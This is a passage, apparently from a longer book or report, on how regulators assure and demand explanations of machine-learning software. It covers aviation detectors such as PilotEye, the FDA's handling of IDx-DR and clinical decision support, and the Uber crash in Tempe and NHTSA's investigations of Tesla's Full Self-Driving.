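8. Someone independent checks that the developers used the data properly and that the data match the requirements.
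9. Finally, engineers verify the whole system against its requirements, as they would with conventional software.

Developers can easily undermine step 5 by testing many networks on the same data and keeping the best, because that network may just happen to suit those data. Cima and colleagues say that any repeated testing of this kind needs careful control.

In this process, the data partly replace the detailed requirements used in DO-178. If the training images for an aircraft detector include no gliders at dusk, the network may miss them, and nobody could find the omission by reading the code. The data therefore have to be complete and representative of the system's operating conditions. As with the spoiler rule at Warsaw, the developers have to think of the unusual cases themselves.

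With good data, developers can make a modest statistical claim about performance. By the rule of three used for failure-free hours, they need about 3,000 independent examples without a miss to be 95 percent confident that a detector misses fewer than one aircraft in 1,000. Successive frames of one video are hardly independent, so developers can't count each frame as a separate example.

The claim also holds only if flights resemble the test data. EASA therefore wants developers to define the conditions the system is designed for, such as light, weather and distance. Onboard software can check whether the camera image resembles the development data and warn the pilot if it doesn't. This software can detect fog, but not the network's failure to spot an aircraft in an ordinary image.

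EASA treats explainability separately from learning assurance. Its 2024 concept paper distinguishes explanations for people who develop, certify or investigate a system from those for people who use it. Developers need to understand why a network fails on certain images, and investigators need recordings of what it received and produced. Pilots need a much shorter explanation, in time to act on it. These needs correspond closely to the design, incident and operation demands, and EASA rightly does not assume that one kind of explanation would satisfy all three.

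Explanations for pilots raise the same problem as the program that generated justifications for its bird identifications after making them, because an account of the network's reasoning might not be true. A display might instead draw a box around a patch of sky and label it "aircraft, 2 miles". The pilot can check this by looking out of the window, which probably makes it more useful than such an account.

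### Rules still in draft

EASA has not yet turned this work into binding rules. It published its first proposed AI regulations in November 2025, covering assurance, human factors and ethics for systems that assist people or work cooperatively with them. Comments closed in March 2026, and AVweb reported in September 2026 that EASA had not yet responded to them. A second proposal will apply the general rules to particular areas of aviation.

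In June 2026, EASA released a new version of its concept paper, which adds reinforcement learning (training by trial and error), symbolic AI, and what the agency calls Level 3, or advanced automation. In some Level 3 operations, the human user might be somewhere else or not present. No pilot could then check a display by looking out of the window, so much more would depend on assurance before the system enters service.

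The FAA has moved in smaller steps. Its 2024 roadmap for AI safety assurance proposes starting with uses where a failure would do little harm and learning from those before going further. It also distinguishes systems that are frozen after training, and so stay the same as the version that passed the tests, from systems that continue to learn in service. The roadmap relies on existing safety rules and industry standards where possible, so it requires less new regulation than EASA's plan. The drawback is that manufacturers know less in advance about what evidence will be enough. Medical device makers had a similar problem under the FDA's 1991 guidance.

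SAE International and EUROCAE have worked on a joint industry standard that both agencies could use, which SAE calls ARP6983 and EUROCAE calls ED-324. It is meant to do for learned components roughly what DO-178 does for conventional software. The two organisations' committees were already working on it when EASA and Daedalean began their first project in 2019. The standard was still a draft in 2025, and it is unclear whether a final version has come out since. Without a final standard, each applicant has to negotiate its own methods with the regulator.

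### The first candidate for certification

PilotEye, which Daedalean developed with the American avionics company Avidyne, is probably the learned system that has come closest to a certificate. It uses cameras and a neural network to detect other aircraft, and displays the results to the pilot of a light aircraft.

Avidyne applied for approval in December 2021, according to Future Transport News' *Artificial Intelligence for Flight Control and Situational Awareness*. The expected certification date has since slipped repeatedly. In May 2023, *The AI co-pilots set to feature on general aviation aircraft first* (Hughes, 2023) reported that Avidyne hoped for FAA certification that year. *First Cockpit Application of Machine Learning Approaches Certification* (Warwick) later gave early 2025 as the expected date. By June 2025, the FAA and EASA had completed two of four planned audits, and AIN (2025)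 expected a certificate by the end of that year.

In October 2025, AOPA, the American association of aircraft owners and pilots, said certification was still under way. CAPA's *EASA opens consultation on artificial intelligence concept paper* attributes another estimate, early 2026, to EASA's AI programme manager. It is unclear whether either agency has since granted the certificate. AOPA also quoted a prediction that the system would probably be the first safety-critical product in civil aviation based on machine learning. If that prediction is right, no airliner had a certified machine-learning component in a safety-critical role in October 2025.

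PilotEye is a cautious first choice because it adds to a pilot's existing means of spotting traffic and doesn't control the aircraft. The companies are seeking approval at level C, where the target failure rate is 10⁻⁵ per hour and DO-178 requires only that tests run every line of code. Level C avoids the strictest coverage objectives, which make the least sense for a neural network, and a long statistical test could show whether the system meets the failure target. A certificate at this level would be a real achievement, but it would be little evidence that a network could meet level A.

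### Is behaviour enough?

Engineers who want to use networks can argue that the problem lies in DO-178, because passengers care what the software does, not whether each weight has a reason. Examiners license human pilots by watching them fly, without knowing anything about their brain cells. Katz and colleagues call large networks incomprehensible to humans, but they proved properties of some small ones that hold for every input in a region, which is more than an examiner can establish about a pilot. Nobody managed to prove anything comparable about the Camry's human-written throttle software.

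Critics can reply that this works only if someone can fully specify the right behaviour. Ten properties of ACAS Xu cover the situations that researchers thought to check, and a network may behave strangely in others. If the evidence from inside the software were given up and not replaced, only the tests would remain, and they are not enough for flight controls. The comparison with pilots is also weak. People fail in familiar ways, so an examiner can assume that a candidate who lands well in rain will not mistake a cloud for a runway. Networks sometimes fail on inputs that look normal to a person.

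I think the critics are right about cameras but less so about ACAS Xu. The ACAS Xu table gives the right advice at 120 million points, independently of the network, and proofs can cover at least some of the space between them. Developers of an aircraft detector have no such table, just a large collection of labelled pictures and a requirement that amounts to "find the other aircraft". Most of the uses manufacturers have in mind for neural networks are closer to the detector.

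## Learned software in medical devices

In April 2018, the FDA authorised IDx-DR, a program that examines photographs of the eye for damage from diabetes. It was the first diagnostic AI system in any field of medicine that the FDA authorised to give a result without a clinician's interpretation. Its makers had to rely on labelled pictures, like the developers of an aircraft detector.

Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the blood vessels of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. It can cause blindness, and treatment works best early. But fewer than half of people with diabetes have their eyes examined as often as they should, which is a good reason to screen them at the clinics they already visit.

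### How IDx-DR works

Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2018), in *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system*, describe the steps:

1. A member of the clinic's staff takes two photographs of each eye, one centred on the optic disc, where the nerve leaves the eye, and one on the fovea, the point of sharpest vision.
2. An algorithm checks the focus, colour, exposure and field of view, and asks for new pictures if they aren't good enough.
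3. Separate detectors look for known signs of the disease, including microaneurysms (tiny bulges in the blood vessels), bleeding and fatty deposits. Most of the detectors are neural networks, which the developers trained on more than a million small patches of retinal images.
4. Another learned algorithm combines the detectors' outputs into one result.

The doctor receives one of two messages, neither of which gives a reason for the result. Retinal Physician's *FDA approves first AI device to detect diabetic retinopathy* quotes both. One reports more than mild retinopathy and advises referral to an eye specialist. The other is negative and advises another test in 12 months.

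An engineer can say what the bleeding detector is for and test it on pictures of bleeding. Developers can therefore trace a requirement to one detector, though not to individual weights inside it. They could not do even this with a single network trained only on final diagnoses.

The separate detectors also help explain some mistakes. In the trial, IDx-DR gave fewer false alarms for people over 65. Abràmoff and colleagues think this is because a membrane in younger eyes reflects more light and can look like fatty deposits.

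### The pivotal trial

In 2017, IDx enrolled 900 people with diabetes at ten primary care practices for its pivotal trial, the main study that a manufacturer relies on for authorisation. None had previously been diagnosed with retinopathy. The staff who photographed their eyes had no previous experience of doing so and received four hours of training.

A certified photographer then took wider, three-dimensional pictures of the same eyes and scanned the retina to measure its thickness. Experts at a reading centre in Wisconsin graded these images without knowing IDx-DR's results. An outside contractor locked the software before the trial and denied IDx access to it until the trial ended. These safeguards mattered because IDx funded the trial and Michael Abràmoff had founded the company.

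The researchers could compare the two sets of results for 819 people:

| | Experts found more than mild disease | Experts did not |
|---|---|---|
| IDx-DR positive | 173 | 65 |
| IDx-DR negative | 25 | 556 |

The test detected the disease in 173 of the 198 people who had it, a sensitivity of 87.4 percent. It correctly cleared 556 of the 621 people who did not, a specificity of 89.5 percent. The researchers had recruited extra people with high blood sugar to find enough cases. After statistical adjustment, the main results were a sensitivity of 87.2 percent and a specificity of 90.7 percent.

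Sensitivity and specificity were both above the targets of 85 and 82.5 percent that the company had discussed with the FDA. The formal statistical test was easier to pass, because it only required ruling out a sensitivity below 75 percent and a specificity below 77.5 percent. The 95 percent confidence interval for sensitivity ran from 81.8 to 91.2 percent, so the true figure could be below the 85 percent target. Another 40 people had no complete expert grading. If the experts had disagreed with IDx-DR about all of them, its sensitivity would have been 80.7 percent.

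IDx-DR also gave no result for 33 people because their images were too poor, and ten of them had the disease. The trial didn't count those ten as misses. That is fair only if doctors follow the product's label and send patients without a result to a specialist.

Most of the misses were less serious cases. IDx-DR identified 37 of the 38 people whose photographs showed sight-threatening disease. Abràmoff and colleagues cite earlier studies in which ophthalmologists who examined the eye directly had a sensitivity of 33 to 73 percent by the same standard. Those studies involved other patients, so the comparison is rough.

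An almost identical version had reached a sensitivity of 97 percent on a laboratory collection of images. Abràmoff and colleagues attribute the drop in the clinics to a stricter reference standard, less experienced photographers and a less selected group of patients. A regulator who had seen only the laboratory result would have expected the system to miss 3 percent of cases, but it missed about 13 percent in the clinics.

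### What the FDA asked about the software

The FDA's decision summary, posted by the consultancy Innolitics as *IDx-DR*, lists much the same documents as one for conventional software would, including a hazard analysis and traceability. The company also had to fully describe the technical parameters, including the algorithms. The FDA noted that IDx-DR could analyse the disease features that matter to a retina specialist, so it did consider the detectors.

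The FDA also wanted to know how much the results depended on who took the pictures. In a separate study, three operators photographed 24 people ten times each, using two cameras of the same model. For 23 of them, IDx-DR gave the same result every time. For the other, one result in ten was different.

The main risk was that the system would miss someone's disease and delay treatment. The FDA accepted this risk partly because retinopathy usually progresses slowly and the next screening may catch it. A false alarm normally leads to an unnecessary visit to a specialist. Flight software can't rely on a check a year later to catch its errors, so the FDA's decision is a weak precedent for aircraft.

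IDx-DR had no close predecessor, so the FDA created a new category for it and turned its conditions into a regulation. According to the eCFR, the official online edition of federal regulations, retinal diagnostic software must come with a "full characterization" of its technical parameters. Other products followed, including EyeArt in 2020. *Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy* (Dvey-Aharon, Livne and colleagues, 2026), published in August, reports three trials of a third product, AEYE-DS, with more than 1,200 patients. The maker of AEYE-DS employs most of the paper's authors.

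IDx-DR is now called LumineticsCore, and its maker is now called Digital Diagnostics. *Artificial intelligence in retinal care* (2026) reports the company's claim that more than 1,000 clinics have used the system. It also reports that the company accepts liability for the system's results by contract, which is unusual. This partly answers Weizenbaum's complaint about vanishing responsibility, since a patient may be able to hold the company responsible for a mistake even if nobody can explain it.

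### London's comparison with drugs

Medicine was better prepared than aviation to accept a system like this. Since 1962, American law has required drug makers to show in controlled studies that a drug works, but not how it works.

In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions*, the philosopher Alex John London (2019) drew on the history of medicine to argue that accuracy should come before explanation. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and it is still uncertain why lithium stabilises mood. London also warned that explanations can mislead. Doctors have adopted treatments on the basis of a theory and later learned from trials that they were useless or harmful. He therefore thought that regulators should demand good evidence of accuracy and restrict each system to the tasks it has been tested on.

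The comparison with drug trials is inexact because they usually measure what happens to patients. The IDx-DR trial measured the software's agreement with experts, not whether using it preserved patients' sight. Later research partly fills this gap. Wolf and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 164 young people with diabetes to an immediate IDx-DR test or a referral to an eye specialist. Everyone in the first group completed an examination within six months, compared with 22 percent of the second.

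A more serious difficulty with comparing learned software to drugs is that the software's accuracy can depend on the hospital and its scanners. Patients respond differently to the same drug, but not because of the hospital's equipment. Zech and colleagues (2018) trained a neural network to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays from two hospital systems. It did well on new X-rays from the same systems but considerably worse on X-rays from a third. The researchers found that a network could also tell which system an X-ray came from more than 99.9 percent of the time. Pneumonia was far more common in one system's X-rays than in the other's, so recognising the system could help a network predict pneumonia, but only at those hospitals.

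The FDA dealt with this problem by authorising IDx-DR for use with one camera, the Topcon NW400. Digital Diagnostics later adapted the system to a cheaper handheld camera that takes one picture of each eye, with less contrast and a narrower view. *Mitigation of AI adoption bias through an improved autonomous AI system* reports that the company ran a new trial at eight primary care sites in 2023.

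Even if the device's accuracy stays the same, the share of its positive results that are correct depends on how common the disease is among the people tested. In the trial, 24 percent of the participants had the disease, and 73 percent of the positive results were correct. If a clinic tested 1,000 people, of whom 100 had the disease, IDx-DR would correctly identify about 87 of the 100 and give about 84 false alarms, assuming the same sensitivity (87.2 percent) and specificity (90.7 percent). Only about half of the positive results would then be correct.

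London's argument holds up well for a fixed version of the software, used with a particular camera in clinics like those in the trial. Outside those conditions, an explanation would be more valuable than he allows, because it could help predict which changes matter. A pharmacologist who knows how the liver breaks down a drug can warn about dangerous combinations before anyone has tested them. Developers of a neural network mostly have to run another study to find out whether a change matters.

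### Rudin's case for interpretable models

Good accuracy on past cases can hide a dangerous mistake. In the 1990s, researchers trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could treat low-risk patients at home. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana et al., 2015) describes how one model, made of readable rules, had learned that asthma lowered the risk. Patients with asthma did die less often in the records, because hospitals had sent them straight to intensive care. They could have died if hospitals had used the rule to send them home.

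A neural network made the most accurate predictions, but the researchers decided not to use it because it might have learned the same rule, or a similar one they hadn't noticed. More testing on old records would not have helped, since following the mistaken rule made predictions on those records more accurate. London could reply that nobody had tested the network for deciding who should go home. Still, the researchers found the danger by reading the rules, before such a trial put anyone at risk.

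The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin (2019) made the general case for interpretable models in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead*. These models are simple enough for people to follow directly, such as a short list of rules or a scoring system that adds up a few points. Rudin argued that a separate explanation of a complicated model can't be completely faithful to it, because a completely faithful explanation would be equivalent to the model and nobody would need the original. If an explanation matches the model's behaviour 90 percent of the time, it is wrong in the other 10 percent, and a doctor can't tell which cases those are.

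Rudin also disputed the common belief that interpretable models must be less accurate. When many models fit the data about equally well, one of them is likely to be simple. The evidence for this is strongest where each input already means something, such as a patient's age or blood pressure. A single pixel has no such meaning, so a short list of rules about pixels would be useless. For images, Rudin suggested networks that compare parts of an image with typical examples, but these networks have a shorter track record than scoring systems.

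IDx-DR partly does this, since its detectors look for signs that doctors recognise. Abràmoff and colleagues argue that this also reduces the risk of racial bias, because the signs are the same in everyone. They found no significant differences in accuracy by race or ethnicity. But only 12 of the 819 people analysed were Asian, so confidence in its accuracy for Asian patients has to come mainly from its design.

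### Do explanations help clinicians?

Many developers keep the complicated model and add an explanation afterwards. For images, this is usually a heat map that highlights the areas with the most influence on the result. Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) criticised these methods in *The false hope of current approaches to explainability in artificial intelligence in health care*. A heat map might highlight part of a lung, but it doesn't show whether the network responded to fluid, the edge of the heart or a flaw in the picture. Doctors have to guess, and they tend to assume that the network used the same feature they would have used. The researchers thought explanations could help developers find faults, but that doctors should not rely on them for reassurance about an individual patient. For that reassurance, the researchers recommended thorough testing, including at other hospitals.

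Experiments since then mostly support their doubts. Jabbour and colleagues (2023) asked 457 American clinicians to diagnose hospital patients with breathing problems, some of them with advice from AI models. Without help, the clinicians were right 73 percent of the time. Advice from an ordinary model raised this by 2.9 percentage points, or by 4.4 points when the advice came with heat maps.

The researchers had also deliberately biased some of the models. For example, one diagnosed pneumonia in patients because they were 80 or older, and its heat maps highlighted irrelevant parts of the X-ray. Biased advice lowered the clinicians' accuracy by 11.3 percentage points without heat maps and by 9.1 with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The irrelevant highlighting was a clue that something was wrong, but few clinicians used it.

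Prinster and colleagues (2024) tested two kinds of explanation with 220 physicians who read chest X-rays with advice from an AI. One kind marked the important area of the image, and the other showed similar earlier cases. When the advice was correct, the physicians were right about 93 percent of the time with marked areas and 85 percent with earlier cases. When the advice was wrong, they were right only about a quarter of the time with either kind. Marking the area seems to have made them quicker to agree with the AI.

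These experiments used prepared cases, and doctors who use a system every day may learn when to distrust it. But the results give little reason to think that a heat map can replace a trial.

### The explanation test in the Cures Act

One American law makes explanation the price of avoiding regulation. In December 2016, Congress passed the 21st Century Cures Act, which removed some software that advises doctors from the legal definition of a medical device. To qualify, the software must meet four criteria, which appear in FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026):

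1. It does not analyse medical images, signals from laboratory tests or patterns from sensors.
2. It works with medical information, such as a patient's diagnosis or a treatment guideline.
3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional.
4. It is meant to let the professional "independently review the basis" for those recommendations, and not rely primarily on them.

The FDA doesn't have to review software if the professional can check the reasons for its output. The fourth criterion is therefore a legal operation demand, although a manufacturer can avoid it by accepting regulation. The criterion doesn't affect IDx-DR, because software that analyses photographs remains a device under the first criterion, however well its output is explained.

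The FDA revised its interpretation on 6 January 2026 and replaced that version on 29 January. *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026) calls it unusual that the agency made such substantial changes on 6 January without asking for public comment.

To meet the fourth criterion, the FDA recommends that manufacturers state in plain language what the software is for, what information it needs, how it works in general, and which data and studies support it. The software should also show relevant facts about the patient and point out any missing or unexpected data. The agency lists machine learning among the methods a manufacturer might describe, so a product that uses it can still meet the criterion.

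Most of this information would be the same for every patient. The FDA adds that doctors benefit from understanding how the software's logic applied to a particular patient. A developer can easily explain this if the software matches a diagnosis to a published guideline. The developer of a neural network could describe the training data and test results, but would find it much harder to show a doctor why the network recommended a certain drug for that patient.

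The FDA also says software for urgent decisions fails the fourth criterion, because the doctor is unlikely to have time to review the software's reasons. The 2022 version put this restriction under the third criterion. Covington's *5 key takeaways from FDA's revised clinical decision support (CDS) software guidance* (2026) says that the move changes little in practice, and that the agency still hasn't explained which decisions count as time-critical.

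The new interpretation is more lenient in other respects. Software that gives a single answer instead of a list of options still fails the third criterion. But the FDA now says it won't enforce the device rules if only one option is medically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. One of its examples is a program that predicts a patient's risk of heart trouble from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test. The FDA would regulate the same program if it predicted the risk for the next 24 hours.

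Wiener worried about machines that finish before their operators can understand them, and the rule on urgent decisions addresses that worry. The rest of the test depends on doctors using the information they get. The FDA warns of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a computer's suggestion, and the experiments with heat maps suggest that this warning is justified. The law requires the manufacturer to make an independent review possible, but it doesn't require anyone to show that doctors carry one out.

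### Planned changes and transparency

American device rules usually require a new submission for a significant change. This suits hardware, which changes slowly, but it is a heavy burden for software makers, as Mintz explains in *Coverage of FDA's AI/ML Medical Devices Workshop* (2021). Developers of learned software often want to retrain it as they collect more data.

In December 2022, Congress allowed manufacturers to agree on changes with the FDA in advance through a predetermined change control plan. If the FDA accepts the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without another submission. In December 2024, the FDA finalised guidance on such plans for AI, recommending that manufacturers describe the changes, explain how they will make and test them, and assess their benefits and risks. For example, a company might plan to retrain a detector on images from more clinics and release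 the new version only if its sensitivity on a separate set of images stays above a stated figure.

IDx-DR already had a simpler arrangement in 2018, a protocol that set out which software changes were big enough to need a new submission. Both arrangements require the company to decide how it will judge an update before it has one to sell. This is a sensible precaution, because many software recalls in the 1990s came from changes made after the first sale. But it depends on tests that can detect whether retraining has made the system worse for a small group of patients.

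In January 2025, the FDA published draft guidance on AI-enabled devices, covering them from design to monitoring after sale. The agency recommends that manufacturers describe the model, its training data, its performance in different groups of patients and its known limitations. It also suggests giving users a short summary, called a model card. These disclosures describe the product and don't oblige anyone to explain a particular result.

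The draft is not yet final. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reported on 2 October that the FDA had made finishing it a priority for the next 12 months. Until it is final, manufacturers have the general guidance on software and whatever the FDA tells them about their own product.

### Thin evidence behind many clearances

The FDA's public list of AI-enabled devices had more than 1,200 entries by July 2025, about three-quarters of them in radiology. Few had a trial like IDx-DR's. Most reached the market through premarket notification, a procedure that often requires no new study of patients. AECL used the same procedure for the Therac-25.

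*Not all AI health tools with regulatory authorization are clinically validated* (Chouffani El Fassi et al., 2024) examined 521 FDA authorisations of AI devices and found no published clinical validation for 226 of them, or 43 percent, and randomised trials for only 22. Some manufacturers may have given the FDA evidence that they never published, but doctors can't use that evidence to judge whether a device suits their patients.

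*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) examined the recall history of 950 AI-enabled devices. Sixty of them had 182 recalls between them, most often because of diagnostic or measurement errors. About 43 percent of the recalls came within a year of authorisation, and devices without clinical validation were more likely to be recalled. An AI-enabled device can be a whole scanner with one learned component, so some of these recalls probably had nothing to do with machine learning.

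These findings weaken the defence of opaque systems more than they weaken London's argument, because he asked for good evidence in place of explanations. IDx-DR's makers provided that evidence, but for many other devices the public has neither an explanation nor a published trial.

### Generative AI and the comparison with doctors

The evidence will be harder to collect for generative AI, which produces text or images in response to open-ended requests. IDx-DR accepts four photographs and gives one of two results, so a trial can cover most of what it does. A chatbot for patients could receive almost any question and might give different answers to the same question.

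In August 2026, the FDA (2026) published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI. Mondaq's *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2026) explains that many of these devices rely on another company's model, and that the manufacturer may know little about the model's training data or design. The manufacturer could then struggle to meet even the design demand.

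The FDA is considering whether to assess these devices in a similar way to how medical schools and hospitals assess doctors. A device would first undergo standard tests of medical knowledge, safety and communication. The manufacturer would then have to show that the device works in real or realistic clinical conditions. According to Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026), the agency is also asking whether it should accept more uncertainty before sale and rely more on monitoring afterwards.

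More than 500 comments had arrived when RAPS published *GenAI*, and their advice conflicted. The comparison with doctors has the same weakness as the comparison with pilots, because a language model may pass the examination and still make a mistake that no medical student would. A new doctor also works under supervision for years, and the FDA would have to decide who supervises the software.

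## Driverless cars

Companies that test driverless cars usually put someone in the driver's seat to supervise the software. On the evening of 18 March 2018, one of Uber's test cars hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The supervisor had been streaming a television show on her phone. The car had detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before the impact, when it was about 350 feet away.

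### Six seconds in Tempe

The main account of the crash is the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The car was a Volvo XC90 to which Uber had added eight radars, eleven cameras, a lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser light) and its own driving software. The software worked in stages:

1. It detected objects and gave each one a label: vehicle, pedestrian, bicycle or "other".
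2. It predicted where each object would go. The prediction depended on the object's earlier positions and on a goal that came with the label. For example, the software expected a vehicle to continue along its lane.
3. It planned a route that avoided the predicted paths.

Some of the second stage's rules were dangerous in combination. Whenever an object's label changed, the software discarded its earlier positions and treated it as new. The software assigned no goal to an object labeled "other", so it predicted that the object would stay where it was. It also assigned no goal to a pedestrian away from a crosswalk. It could still predict a pedestrian's path from their movement if it kept the label "pedestrian" for long enough, but it never gave the woman that label.

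| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
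| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

All this time, she was walking across the road. At 1.5 seconds the software planned to steer around her, but at 1.2 seconds it determined that it no longer could.

It then held back from braking for one second. Uber had built in this delay to keep the car from braking violently when the software detected hazards that weren't there. The operator was supposed to step in, but the car did not alert her when the delay began. When it ended, even the hardest braking the software allowed could not have prevented the collision. Uber had designed the car to alert the operator and slow down gradually in that situation, rather than brake hard to soften the impact. The operator took the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit the woman at 39 miles an hour.

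The delay probably mattered less than it seems. The software could brake at up to 7 metres per second squared, but its limit on sudden changes in braking meant it needed 1.4 seconds to reach that level. Simple arithmetic suggests the car would still have been going faster than 30 miles an hour at impact if the software had started braking at once and kept to both limits. The software had lost the important seconds earlier, while the label kept changing.

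The NTSB named the operator's inattention as the probable cause. She had spent about a third of the drive looking down towards her phone. An attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react, and could probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe. But research has consistently found that people are bad at watching for the rare failures of an automatic system. The NTSB also blamed Uber's poor safety culture. Five months before the crash, the company had removed the second operator from its cars. It had a camera pointed at the remaining operator, but supervisors rarely checked the video.

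Uber had also arranged for Volvo's own emergency braking to switch off whenever Uber's software was driving, partly because the two sets of radars might interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movements, assuming perfect sensors, and the braking system avoided her in 17 of them.

Prosecutors decided in 2019 not to charge Uber. The operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

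### What the logs left unexplained

Uber gave investigators its logs and a playback of what the sensors picked up, a record NASA didn't have for any of the Toyotas that owners complained about. The investigators could therefore trace each wrong prediction to a rule that somebody had written. Someone at Uber could presumably have said why the software discarded an object's earlier positions, even if the reason was bad.

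Nobody has published a similar reason for the labels. The timeline records when the classifier, the part of the software that chose the labels, changed them, but not why. The NTSB's more technical *Vehicle Automation Report* doesn't explain the changes either. That report and the final report both say the system never classified her as a pedestrian because she was crossing away from a crosswalk and the design did not allow for jaywalkers. This explains why the software didn't predict that she would cross, but hardly why it didn't recognise her as a pedestrian, since the final report also says that the system could identify pedestrians and only failed to assign them jaywalking as a possible goal.

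Distance may explain the first few labels. The woman was about 100 metres away when the lidar first detected her, so the classifier may have had little data to use. But the label changed again when the car was only about 27 metres away. Perhaps the training data included few people pushing bicycles. An investigator could test this by removing the bicycle from the recorded data and running the classifier again, but the NTSB describes no such test.

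Uber ran the recorded data through a version of its software from September 2018. It reported that this version recognised the woman as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the impact and would have begun braking more than four seconds before it. If so, the sensors had collected enough information to recognise her and brake earlier. The result doesn't show what was wrong with the old classifier, because Uber had changed several other things.

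Uber also didn't need to know why its classifier mislabeled objects. The new software kept an object's earlier positions even when its label changed, allowed for jaywalkers and no longer waited before braking. Volvo's emergency braking stayed on while Uber's software was driving. As with the interlocks on the Therac-25, engineers made the car safer by relying less on the part they couldn't explain. They could do this because the classifier's output passed through rules written by engineers before it affected the brakes.

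### One network from camera to steering

An end-to-end driving network removes most of that separation. It takes in camera images and produces steering and speed commands, or a path for the car to follow. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University built a simple one in the late 1980s. In 2016, the chipmaker Nvidia described a more capable version with about 250,000 weights. Its engineers recorded road images along with a human driver's steering, then trained the network to produce the same steering from the images. They also added shifted images with corrected steering to teach the network to return to the middle of the lane. They did not label the lane markings or program the network to detect them.

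Tesla brought the idea to ordinary customers in early 2024 with a version of Full Self-Driving (FSD), which still requires the driver to watch the road. Tesla said a single network had replaced more than 300,000 lines of written code for city streets. That is slightly more than the whole Camry program that NASA examined. Tesla hasn't published enough about the design for outsiders to know how much written code remains.

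If a car like this had hit the woman in Tempe, an investigator could have had the camera images, the car's speed, the steering and braking commands, and perhaps the planned path. Anyone with the right version of the software could run the images through the network again. But there might not be a list of labels, or a rule about when to discard an object's earlier positions. The whole process, from image to braking, would be as opaque as the classifier in Uber's car.

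Replaying the images does allow experiments. Nvidia's engineers later found the parts of the image that most affected their network's steering, which were mostly lane markings and other cars. Shifting only those parts sideways changed the steering almost as much as shifting the whole image, while shifting the background had much less effect. This is better evidence than a heat map alone because it tests whether the highlighted areas actually affect the steering. However, keeping to a lane is much simpler than deciding whether someone is about to cross.

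Developers can also train a network to produce intermediate outputs, such as boxes around other road users or a map of the occupied space. These are more useful for explaining the car's behaviour if the driving output depends on them. In UniAD, a research system from 2023, the planning stage uses information from earlier stages that track objects and predict their movement, so an investigator can see which stage went wrong. In other designs, the boxes come from a side branch that may not affect the driving output. The screen could then show a box around a pedestrian even though the car was driving without taking her into account, so the box wouldn't explain what the car did.

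Companies can also choose a design between the two extremes. Waymo, the driverless taxi company, says it trains the parts of its system together but still produces an explicit list of objects and road features, which other software can check.

### What NHTSA asked Tesla for

NHTSA began investigating FSD in October 2024, after four crashes in poor visibility. The agency says that FSD relies only on cameras, according to a passage quoted in *Feds Question Using Tesla FSD in Fog or Sun Glare*. Sun glare, fog or dust can obscure their view. FSD therefore includes a degradation detection system, which is supposed to detect when this happens and warn the driver.

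NHTSA described the suspected defect entirely in terms of FSD's behaviour, saying that it failed to detect poor visibility and to warn the driver appropriately. The agency wanted to know about other similar crashes and the timing, purpose and capabilities of any updates. It also wanted Tesla's assessment of how those updates affected safety.

Seventeen months later, the count had reached nine crashes, one of them fatal. NHTSA (2026) then opened an engineering analysis, a more detailed stage that often comes before a recall. Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD* reports that the analysis covers about 3.2 million cars and that the agency is concerned Tesla may be under-reporting such crashes. Tesla had produced an update by then, but CBT News' *NHTSA escalates Tesla FSD investigation after additional crashes* reports that it might have prevented only three of the nine.

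NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* asks for more information about the system's capabilities and Tesla's design strategies, testing and timelines. Much like the FDA's demands on AECL, this demand about design comes after the product is in use, in this case by millions of customers. The agency can test whether the warning comes in time without explaining any of the system's weights. The public may learn much less than the agency. Tesla's *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2025) asked the agency to withhold everything the company had marked as confidential in a submission about 22 reported incidents.

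A second investigation shows that the usual questions are hard to apply to a single network. NHTSA's *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025) covers about 2.9 million cars and concerns violations such as driving through red lights. In *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025), the agency says it will assess whether FSD can "accurately detect and appropriately respond to" signals, signs and lane markings. Uber's car detected and responded in separate steps, with a separate record of each. If a car driven by an end-to-end network runs a red light, there may be no record of whether the network detected the light.

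Tesla's answers to that request were due on 19 January 2026. Ott (2026) reported in *Tesla granted more time in US investigation into its self-driving tech* that NHTSA extended the deadline to 23 February. Tesla told the agency that it expected to process only ten incidents a week for three of the questions. By then the agency was investigating 62 complaints. Many of the drivers in the crashes said the car had given no warning before it behaved erratically, so the operation demand was not met either.

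### Three standards after ISO 26262

ISO 26262 covers hazards caused by malfunctions. Uber's system reported no sensor or system failure in Tempe, and its braking rules worked as the company had designed them. ISO 21448 covers hazards like this one, where nothing has broken but the design isn't good enough for the situation. A preliminary version came out in 2019 and the full standard in 2022.

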